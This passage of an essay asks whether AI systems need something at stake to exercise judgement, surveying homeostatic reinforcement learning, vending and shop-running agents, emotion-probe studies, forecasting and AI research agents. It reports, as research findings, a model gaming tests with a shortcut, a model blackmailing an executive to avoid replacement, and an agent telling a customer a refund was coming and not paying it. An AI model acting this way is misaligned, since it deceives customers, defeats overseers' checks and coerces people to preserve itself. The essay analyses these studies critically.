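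The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently defended a biological view of consciousness. He argues that the brain's basic job is to keep a living body within survivable limits, and that consciousness may depend on processes that reach down to the metabolism of single cells. On this view, tracking a variable called "energy" does not make a program need energy, just as simulating digestion does not make a computer digest anything.

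Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, reply that a system made of other materials could have a stake if it played the same role. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, make this argument about emotion with the example of a group under threat. The group has no single body, yet its attention narrows towards the threat and it decides faster. They conclude that emotion does not require a biological basis, although they doubt that present language models have emotions.

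Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes a position between the two. Zare accepts that the material a system is made of doesn't matter, but distinguishes a need from a description of one. A language model can ignore a statement that its battery is low, and later text can contradict it. But a flat battery limits what a robot can do next, regardless of what the robot represents. Zare allows that a system made of text could have needs in this sense if something outside the text actually constrained it.

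This is a sensible distinction, but it may not be enough to give a machine a stake. A robot vacuum cleaner monitors its charge and returns to its dock when the charge runs low. Few people think a flat battery is bad for the robot, because someone can recharge it a year later and it will work as before. Jonas can explain why an animal is different, since an animal that stops metabolising for a year is dead. But if only systems that perish when they stop can have a stake, almost no machine has one, and most of the soft robots that Man and Damasio have in mind are excluded too.

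### Reward as the relief of a need

Need also has a mathematical form, which engineers can use whether or not the machine really needs anything. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate it from the state of the body. They call the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, or set point, the "drive". The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. For a single quantity, such as blood sugar, the simplest version is:

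drive = |set point − level|

reward = drive before − drive after

If an animal's set point is 10 and its level is 6, its drive, the distance between the two, is 4. Eating something that raises the level by 3, to 9, reduces the drive to 1, so the reward is 4 − 1 = +3. If an animal already at 9 eats the same thing, it overshoots to 12 and its drive rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. A fixed score for the food could not capture this difference.

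The full version raises the distance for each quantity, such as temperature or water, to a power *n*, adds the results, and takes the *m*th root of the total. With suitable values of *n* and *m*, food becomes more rewarding the hungrier the animal is. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, for example, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the distance. A gain of 1 is then worth 36 − 25 = 11 to an animal at level 4, but only 4 − 1 = 3 to an animal at level 8.

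Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards over time also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. Without that discount, the total depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. Going from 6 to 9 to 10 earns 3 + 1 = 4, and going from 6 to 1 to 10 also earns −5 + 9 = 4, although an animal at level 1 may be close to death. If the second reward counts for 90% of its value, the safe route earns 3.9 and the dangerous one 3.1.

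The theory fits some animal behaviour. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to the eating habits of simulated agents with neural networks.

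But a programmer can also calculate the +3 and the −1 in a spreadsheet. The equations describe how a need should guide choice, and a program can follow them without having the need. If homeostatic reward makes a machine choose better, this could be because many human purposes call for enough of something but not too much, and a set point expresses that better than a goal of getting as much as possible.

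### A network whose mistakes affect its learning

Man and Damasio later joined Hartmut Neven of Google to build a small system meant to have a real need. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they criticise earlier "homeostatic" machines for merely keeping arbitrary numbers within a range. In 2000, for instance, Di Paolo simulated light-seeking robots that recovered after he inverted their field of vision. By Man and colleagues' standard, those robots were not vulnerable, because their own activity could not damage their ability to operate.

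Their system was a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 9. It could damage its own learning rate. If the rate is too low, the network hardly learns, and if it is too high, each new example wipes out what the network learned from earlier ones. The researchers gave the digits effects like those of drinks. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate, as a stimulant would, and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it.

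At regular intervals, for example after every 100 digits, the network faced a choice about the digit in front of it:

1. It guessed which digit it was looking at, and so whether "ingesting" it would raise or lower the learning rate.
2. It made two simulated copies of itself, one with the changed rate and one with the present rate.
3. Each copy learned from the most recent digits, and the program measured how accurately it then classified them.
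4. If the copy with the changed rate did better, the network ingested the digit and took on the new rate. Otherwise it rejected the digit.

The learning rate started at 0.005 and changed in steps of 0.0005, so ten bad choices in a row could have stopped the network from learning.

The researchers then made the environment unreliable by swapping labels. After one swap, for example, every image of a zero counted as a "nine" and every nine as a "zero". This is called concept shift, and something similar happens to a holiday recommendation system when a pandemic starts. A swap could also reverse a digit's effect on the network, so that a digit that had sedated it now stimulated it. Man and colleagues compared their network with one that had a fixed learning rate and one whose rate drifted at random. They ran each network 20 times, on the digits and on a similar set of pictures of clothes.

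When the labels did not change, the network with the constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse with up to about ten label swaps per pass through the data. The order reversed when swaps became very frequent. At 500 per pass, or one for every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance (about 10% with ten digits), while the homeostatic one kept improving. In a further test, stable periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps. The homeostatic network had the best average performance, but it raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent and lowered it slowly afterwards, so it later did rather badly in stable periods.

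### Whether the vulnerability did the work

Man and colleagues say the experiment shows the advantage of having "skin in the game". A more mundane explanation is that the homeostatic network could adjust its learning rate to suit the labels and the other two networks could not. A high rate works better when labels keep changing, and a low rate when they stay the same. A learner can make this adjustment without being in danger.

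The published pseudocode gives more reason for doubt. The researchers say a network that misidentifies a digit can wrongly predict its effect. But in the pseudocode, the program changes the learning rate according to the label the network *guessed*. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, it tests a higher rate, and it gets that rate if it accepts the digit. So if the program they ran matches the pseudocode, misreading a digit can change whether the network tries a higher or lower rate, but it has no unexpected effect on the network.

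They also say that the network has an incentive to classify better, because it depends on its own classifications. But training adjusts the classifying weights in the ordinary way, to reduce labelling errors. The calculation of those errors doesn't include the learning rate or the danger of losing it. The stake affects how fast the network learns but doesn't give it another aim.

The most useful extra comparison would be a network that runs the same test at the same intervals but tries both a higher and a lower learning rate each time, whatever digit it sees. This network would have the adaptive learning rate without the vulnerability. It would probably do at least as well as the homeostatic network, because the digits only restrict which changes the homeostatic network can try. If it did clearly worse, that would suggest the vulnerability helps. A simpler check would use a constant rate,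 set to the level where the homeostatic network's rate settled in the stormiest condition. That might recover much of the advantage in constant storms, though not when the weather changes.

Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their network with Adam, a standard training method that automatically adjusts the size of each change. They argue that methods like Adam work poorly in changing environments because they rely on a running record of past corrections, which may be out of date. This could be right, but it concerns which adaptive method works best. An engineer could accept all the experiment's results and conclude only that a fixed learning rate is a poor choice when the labels keep changing.

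### Agents with bills to pay

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in situations where the models must cover their costs or stop. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order stock and set prices. The simulation ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. In the first tests, in early 2025, the best models made money on average, but every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got sidetracked. In one run, a model decided that its business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

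The threat of bankruptcy did not prevent these mistakes, which look like failures to keep track of facts over a long period. Later models have done much better at the task but have shown another problem. In 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, told a customer that a refund was coming and then did not pay it. That was shrewd in a narrow sense, but it is hardly the kind of judgement that having something to lose is supposed to teach.

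Masumori and Ikegami (2025) made survival more explicit by placing language-model agents in a simulated world where each agent used up energy and "died" when it had none left. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly patch of poison, many gave up the task to stay alive, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33%. A person might call that good judgement or disobedience, depending on what the treasure was worth.

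But Andon Labs pays for the computing in Vending-Bench whether or not the vending machine makes a profit, and no model loses anything when a simulated agent dies. Each model reads that its money or energy is low and acts in line with descriptions in its training data. By Zare's standard, a report of low money or energy is only a description of a need. An agent that had to buy its computing time with its earnings would come closer to having a need, because it would stop running when the money ran out, even if it had lost track of the balance.

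### Signals and losses

Results like these are easy to misread because a signal can steer a choice without anything being bad for the chooser. In animals, the signal and the harm usually occur together, since a burn hurts and also damages the skin. But people with congenital insensitivity to pain suffer the damage without the signal, and in overeating the signal is positive even though the result is bad. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a food's benefit from its taste, so very tasty food can produce a high reward while pushing the body further from its set point.

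When researchers show that a language model avoids something, they have found a signal. To show that the model has a stake, they would also have to show that what it avoids would leave it worse off. Most of the evidence about current models concerns only the signal.

### Points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from research on animals. Some animals will put up with uncomfortable temperatures to get better food, but only up to a point, which is some evidence that they feel the discomfort. The researchers asked nine language models to play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They told the models to get as many points as they could, but also that choosing 3 would cause them momentary pain. They varied the stated intensity of the pain from 1 to 10 or from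 "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

All nine models chose 3 every time when it carried no pain, but they differed when it did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain rating was low and mostly switched once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. Some answers varied oddly with the wording. Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", but only 8% of the time when it was "excruciating".

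Keeling and colleagues concluded that some models have a fairly detailed representation of how pain and pleasure motivate people, but did not claim that the models feel either. This seems right, because the game ended once a model chose 3. Unlike an animal that accepts a shock and then receives it, the model suffered no loss and was not told of one. Its answer is therefore closer to a prediction of what someone in pain would do.

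Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the internal activity of one model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, as it played the same game. They found a direction in that activity that separated prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure. Pushing the activity along this direction changed how strongly the model preferred 2 over 3, so its choice depended partly on internal activity related to pain and pleasure. But the difference appeared in the first layers of the network, and a simple count of words in the prompt could also distinguish many of the cases, which suggests that part of the signal was just the word "pain".

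The design makes the result harder to interpret because choosing 3 brings pain and choosing 2 brings pleasure, so the pain and the pleasure both give the model a reason to choose 2. If the model has an internal state that works like pain, it isn't obvious which way strengthening that state should move the choice. A clearer test would attach pain to each number in turn and check whether the same internal state always pushed the model away from the painful one.

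### Threats and tips

Users have tried to give language models a stake more directly, by promising them money or threatening them. In May 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this later that year on difficult science and engineering questions, adding promises of large tips to some prompts and threats to others. On average, neither made a significant difference. The additions sometimes made a model do better or worse on a particular question, but a user could not have predicted which.

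This counts against the idea that models hold back effort until someone gives them a reason to try. We can infer little from it about real stakes, because no model received a tip or came to any harm. Larger payments did little for the students in Nairobi either. A threat might matter more in a long task, where a model can take shortcuts, and there is some evidence that a state resembling panic matters more there.

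### Desperation and cheating

The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers asked the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They could then track these patterns during other tasks, or amplify one to see what changed.

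In one test, the model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first attempt was correct but too slow. The "desperate" pattern was weak at the start, grew with each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work on other lists. The pattern faded once the shortcut passed. Across a set of similar tasks, amplifying "desperate" made the model cheat more, and amplifying "calm" made it cheat less. Sometimes the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical even with "desperate" amplified, so a reader would have seen no sign of the pattern's influence.

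A test involving blackmail produced similar results. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, who learns that he is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Goldenberg and Gross report that this rose to 72% when the researchers amplified "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite. The version that Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.

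Moderate anger led to more blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Suppressing the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail, which is a little like Damasio's theory that a bad feeling about an option holds people back from it. Desperation undermined the model's judgement but nervousness seems to have restrained the model, so the experiments don't show that emotion-like states always make judgement worse. The desperate pattern also faded when the tests passed, although the program still didn't do what it was supposed to. Like the physician who spread typhoid while confirming his hunches, the model had a signal that responded to apparent success.

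It is debatable how far these patterns deserve to be named after emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that a much simpler method, which averages fixed numerical codes for the words in a text, can also identify the emotion, even when the text never names it. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife contains many words that often occur near "desperate". Anthropic's partial answer is another test, in which a user said they had taken some Tylenol and the researchers changed only the dose. The "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became dangerous. The word-averaging method also can't explain why amplifying a pattern changes what the model does, and the paper tested only whether the method could detect emotions.

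Goldenberg and Gross object that a real emotion reorganises how a creature thinks. Fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the danger lasts. They say that a language model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations whatever emotion it represents, so its "fear" is just another influence on the next word. But a frightened person's brain doesn't rewire itself within seconds either, and what a language model attends to does depend on its internal state. Researchers could measure whether a model that represents desperation considers fewer options or gives up on a line of reasoning sooner. If it did, that would help explain how the signal works, but wouldn't show whether the model had anything to be desperate about.

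### What could be bad for a language model

Anthropic reports one case that comes closer to a real constraint. The "desperate" pattern became active during a long programming session when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. When the budget runs out, the session stops, whatever Claude has written about it. The budget therefore seems to meet Zare's requirement that a need must limit a system from outside its own representations.

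It is harder to say what would be worse off when the session stops. The model's stored weights are unchanged, and other copies of it are working in thousands of other conversations. The task may be left unfinished, but that is the user's loss. Perhaps the conversation itself has an interest in continuing, but that would be strange, since every conversation ends and most end because the user has what they wanted. Anthropic also found that the emotion patterns mostly reflect what is relevant to the current text. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's feelings, and then may return to Claude's own. These findings give no evidence of a lasting concern that the end of a session could frustrate.

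Replacement raises the same difficulty. Alex, the email assistant in the blackmail test, has a great deal to lose, but he is a character, and the model that played him would have gone on existing if he had been replaced. The model's behaviour still matters, because a model that acts as if its survival were at stake can do real damage even if its survival is not.

Giving machines a real stake in their own survival could be a bad way to improve their judgement. Man and colleagues joke about the obvious risk of robots built to preserve themselves, and suggest giving the robots more feeling so that they can understand that others have interests too. Zare warns that a self-preserving system can be dangerous and that having needs does not make its values acceptable. An agent that had to earn its computing time would have a financial interest in every piece of advice it gave, and it might earn more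 from a quick sale than from honest advice, as estate agents do.

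## Language models: decisions learned from other people's experience

People write down many of their decisions and the results. Engineers train language models on this record, so a model can learn from someone else's loss without bearing one itself. If the acquisition claim holds for machines as well as people, such a model should know a lot and still decide badly.

### Text, ratings and tests

In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts it to make the correct word more probable. Suppose one text is a doctor's report about a man who went home after pneumonia although he had seemed slow to answer that morning, and it ends by saying that the hospital "readmitted" him five days later. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. If it gave "readmitted" a probability of 0.05,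 the penalty is about 3.0, and at 0.20 it would be about 1.6. Over thousands of such reports, a model can lower its penalty by learning which details tend to come before a relapse, including slow answers. Aristotle's physician learns in a similar way when he remembers that a remedy helped Callias and Socrates.

The record is patchy, though. Doctors rarely publish a report on a patient who went home and stayed well, so a model that learned only from reports would probably overestimate the danger of discharge. It would also miss whatever the writers didn't notice. A doctor who follows up all her own patients has far fewer cases, but they are a fairer sample.

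Companies also train models on people's ratings. In one common method, raters choose between two answers, and engineers train a separate program to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. The company then trains the model to write answers that score highly. Raters usually choose before anyone has acted on either answer, as Silver and Sutton complained, so this stage mostly teaches the model what people approve of.

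Some tasks allow a better check. A computer program either passes its tests or fails them, and engineers can reward the model accordingly. Similarly, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers of forecasting systems give a model only the data that existed before a past event and see how different instructions or information would have changed its forecast. They can wipe its memory and repeat this as often as they like, whereas a person who remembers who won an election can't forecast it again.

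### Whether borrowed judgement counts

One reply is that a model trained this way has only borrowed its judgement from doctors. They lay awake over the patients in those reports, some of whom died. On this view, the model passes on what the doctors learned, much as a sign warning of thin ice passes on what someone once found out.

Language models did learn most of what they can do from other people's experience, but people get most of their knowledge in the same way. A medical student who reads that a drug damages the kidneys did not discover it, and the patients it harmed may have died before she was born, yet nobody thinks the knowledge is any less hers. Judgement is harder to pass on than a fact, but a junior doctor acquires some of it by watching a good senior one. If learning from others disqualified the model's judgement, it would also disqualify that part of the junior doctor's. She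 will go on to add experience of her own, but to show that she needs it, one would have to find something she can't do without it.

Some philosophers think that origins matter. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson held that it can't recognise them or mean anything by its words, because it never learned them. Many people find this hard to accept. Even if he was right, a language model differs from the replica, because a chain of causes runs from the patients through the doctors' writing to the model. Davidson's argument also requires only a history of learning, whether or not that history was painful.

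"Borrowed" could instead mean that a model can only repeat verdicts people have already reached. This is a claim about performance, and researchers can test it by asking the model questions that nobody could answer when it was trained.

### Forecasting against people

Forecasting supplies many such questions. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, launched a benchmark called FutureEval to compare AI systems with people. Its professional forecasters were still ahead, but Metaculus projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

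On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship *Hondius*. The scoring favoured those who stayed closest to the right answer for longest. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system alone and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its ForecastBench questions.

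These results are impressive but have limits. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "level" means the institute could not statistically tell the two apart. The people who enter the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest lasts only four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still forecast better over periods of years, though nobody has had time to test this properly.

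The human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, so they had a small stake in being right. Liang's reputation was at risk. His system won even though, as far as anyone can tell, it had nothing to gain or lose. If forecasting takes judgement, this result counts against the exercise claim.

But perhaps forecasting takes less judgement than people thought. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by someone who works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than ours because it lacks the unspoken sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. He now thinks this matters less than he once supposed. He argues that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long, and that an AI system can do the analysis. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it searched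 Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The language models that beat students at the gambling task had a similar advantage, because they could see a full list of past results.

This explains a good deal, but analysis can't remove the need for judgement. Suppose that infections spread beyond the passengers in 3 of the last 20 outbreaks on ships, but in 3 of the 5 that involved a virus people can catch from each other. The historical rate is 15% for all the outbreaks and 60% for those involving such a virus. A forecaster has to decide which group the new outbreak belongs with, and more data on past outbreaks won't settle that. This is Kant's problem of telling whether a case falls under a rule. A system can't win forecasting contests if it regularly chooses the wrong group.

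Decisions also require more than ordinary forecasts, because the doctor needs to know what will happen *if* she sends her patient home. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions like this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. The systems seemed not to have fully understood the questions, and fear of being wrong would not obviously fix that. It is also harder to practise on conditional questions, because if the condition is never met, nobody finds out what would have happened.

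### Moral advice and treatment decisions

The best-known comparison of moral advice is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Dillion and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

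Ratings are a weak test of a system whose makers trained it to earn good ratings. A model can learn to sound balanced and kind without learning which advice will help. Dillion and colleagues didn't follow up with anyone who took the advice, so their title is right to say "perceived". The comparison also does little to test whether an adviser needs a stake in the outcome, because Appiah was advising strangers about their own families and jobs and didn't have to live with the results either.

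Medicine offers firmer standards. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five written cases about managing patients, where there is often no single right answer. They randomly assigned half the doctors to use GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Those doctors scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others on a marking scheme that experts had drawn up. GPT-4 working alone, in the position of the doctor who reads an anonymous chart from another country, did about as well as the doctors who used it. But the people who wrote the cases had already chosen which details to include.

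A study in Nairobi came closer to ordinary practice. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics, built a tool on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible errors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

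The tool had to pick out the problem unprompted, which is part of the noticing that Elliot failed to do at home. But it worked from what the clinician had typed, so it couldn't warn her about the old man's slowness if she hadn't recorded it. The clinicians also made the final decisions, and they had to answer to patients, colleagues and employers. So the study shows that a system with no stake in the outcome can improve the judgement of people who have one, but not that it could replace them.

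### Judgement as prediction

Some researchers think that the quality of a language model's answers is irrelevant to whether it exercises judgement. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to forming a judgement in light of one's values, and argue that language models do something different at each. They describe a model's text generation as a random walk in which it repeatedly picks a likely next word. At the last stage, they say, people feel accountable because their errors affect their relationships, livelihoods and identities. They argue that a model's errors "carry no internal repercussions" and that its judgement is only a prediction about words.

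An error during training does have a repercussion, since the training program changes the model in response. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can reply that they don't mean this kind of repercussion, because nothing suggests that it is bad for the model. But stakes are only one of the many differences they list, and several others concern missing information. For example, they say a model reading a transcript may take sarcasm for sincerity because it can't hear the speaker's voice. A person reading the same transcript might make the same mistake, however much she had to lose.

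They also claim that language models can't monitor their own uncertainty, and that a model therefore "must predict" where a person could withhold judgement. The strong form of this claim is hard to defend given the forecasting results, because a system that was equally confident about everything would score badly.

The evidence they find most telling comes from *The simulation of judgment in large language models* (2025), by Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi. Six language models rated the reliability of news outlets, and their ratings largely matched those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that assess the news media. The researchers then had models and non-experts follow the same steps: choosing criteria, fetching content from an outlet and justifying a verdict. The models seemed to rely more than the people did on the content's wording and on associations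 from their training, and they showed some political bias. Loru and colleagues warn that a model may confuse an outlet's style with its reliability.

A well-written hoax could exploit this weakness. Missing stakes don't explain it well, since the people in the experiment had no stake in the outlets either. A more direct explanation is that the models had done far more reading about news outlets than checking of news stories against events. Training on stories that later proved true or false might correct this, and so might requiring the model to check a few claims before giving its verdict.

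Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the problem persists even when a model's answers are accurate. They call it "epistemia", the feeling of knowing something without having judged it. This is a reasonable worry about readers who accept a finished answer. But as an argument that the model itself doesn't judge, it has the same weakness as Brian Cantwell Smith's definition, in that no record of good decisions could count against it.

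### Two rejected papers

Research requires judgements that are hard to score, such as when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested such judgement by giving an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

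The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed almost every technical fault. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' early ideas were sensible and fairly similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when they failed, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect a certain kind of change in data and concluded that no such method could exist.

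On Haugeland's account, a scientist with nothing invested might well drop a good theory at the first bad result, and these agents did almost exactly that. They also stopped work early. Both used less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewing program had rejected the paper again. A doctoral student whose career depended on the paper would probably have worked until the last minute. This may be the best recent evidence for the view that the agents lacked something because they had nothing at stake.

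But the agents' trouble went beyond a lack of effort. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a set-up that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults. Neither agent seems to have had a good sense of what the budget was for, since one did too little with it and the other spent it too fast. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models learned about time from human writing and underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours.

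A career at stake would also have brought a temptation to keep claims that were easier to publish, and some ambitious students would have given in to it. Most of the colleagues surveyed before the experiment expected the agents to pick out flattering results, but the researchers found no sign of this in the records. The agents had begun with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

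The agents had most of the information they needed. In about fifteen rounds of review, the reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important, adding caveats instead of starting again. Dread of rejection might lead a human researcher to start again, or just to add caveats too. On long runs, the agents also lost track of instructions as the software condensed their earlier work to save space, and both final papers broke a page limit the agents had been told about.

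More training could supply what was missing if someone could reliably tell which research is good. Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviews might eventually do this, but two bad papers aren't enough to test the idea, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers who designed the study disclose that they are known for thinking it unlikely that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They also acknowledge that their co-authors disagree about whether to call the failure poor judgement, a lack of creativity or getting stuck on an idea.

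### The shop in the lunchroom

Running a shop should be a good way to learn from consequences, because bad decisions reduce the shop's balance. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius was the owner and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

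Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and gave one away. When someone pointed out that it was offering a staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, it agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

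Claudius had the warning, the losses and a clear explanation of one cause, but it didn't change its behaviour for long. The losses were Anthropic's, so Claudius arguably never bore them, but it had plenty of reasons to stop. Anthropic listed learning and memory among the main difficulties. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it relied on notes and lost any lesson it failed to write down or look up.

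Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the second phase, reports that weeks with a loss had become rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and given Claudius better tools, including a customer database, reminders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic thought was one of the most useful changes. Claudius's prices went up, and the delivery times it promised became longer and more realistic. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed, but none of them made losing money any worse for Claudius.

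Anthropic did try to put pressure on Claudius by adding a second AI agent as chief executive, called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and required Claudius to report back. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic concluded that the executive hadn't helped much and may have done harm. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so the arrangement was a poor test of accountability. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps when people expect to answer to a well-informed audience, which Claudius didn't have.

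Anthropic compares the new procedures to institutional memory, which lets employees avoid mistakes that others made before them. People commonly borrow judgement in this way. For example, a new cashier who has never lost any money can follow a checklist that the shop probably wrote after someone else did.

Claudius went on making mistakes when customers set out to trick it. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a US law of 1958 forbids. When a customer reported shoplifting, it tried to hire him as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Many human shopkeepers don't know about the onion law either, but one trading with her own savings would surely have refused more of the discounts and giveaways. Anthropic suspects that Claudius granted them because it was trained to be helpful, and so behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. Having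 no savings at stake could also explain the giveaways, but the training explains why clearer instructions reduced them, since instructions can tell a model to put profit ahead of a customer's wishes but can't give it savings to lose.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, every model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, facing the same threat of bankruptcy and some dishonest suppliers. As of September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average over five runs, Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200 and GPT-6 Astra with about $15,500. Because all the models faced the same threat, it can't explain why GPT-6 Astra finished with nearly twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools steadily all year and find goods at low prices.

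Real shops are harder to run. In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). An SFGate reporter, whose article is excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that the money was down to $60,000 after about five months. He met no other customers and saw little that anyone would need. Luna kept asking staff to pick up a loose coaster, which was actually an electrical cover built into the floor.

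Luna seems to have chosen its stock badly, and a human owner losing $40,000 might have changed it sooner. But Andon Labs took on the lease, and the rent of $7,500 a month comes to $37,500 over five months. If Luna had to pay that from the same money, it accounts for nearly the whole loss. The coaster is a clearer case, because an assistant in the shop would have learned what it was by trying to pick it up once, while Luna saw only photographs and apparently kept no record of the answer.

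### Teaching a model to judge

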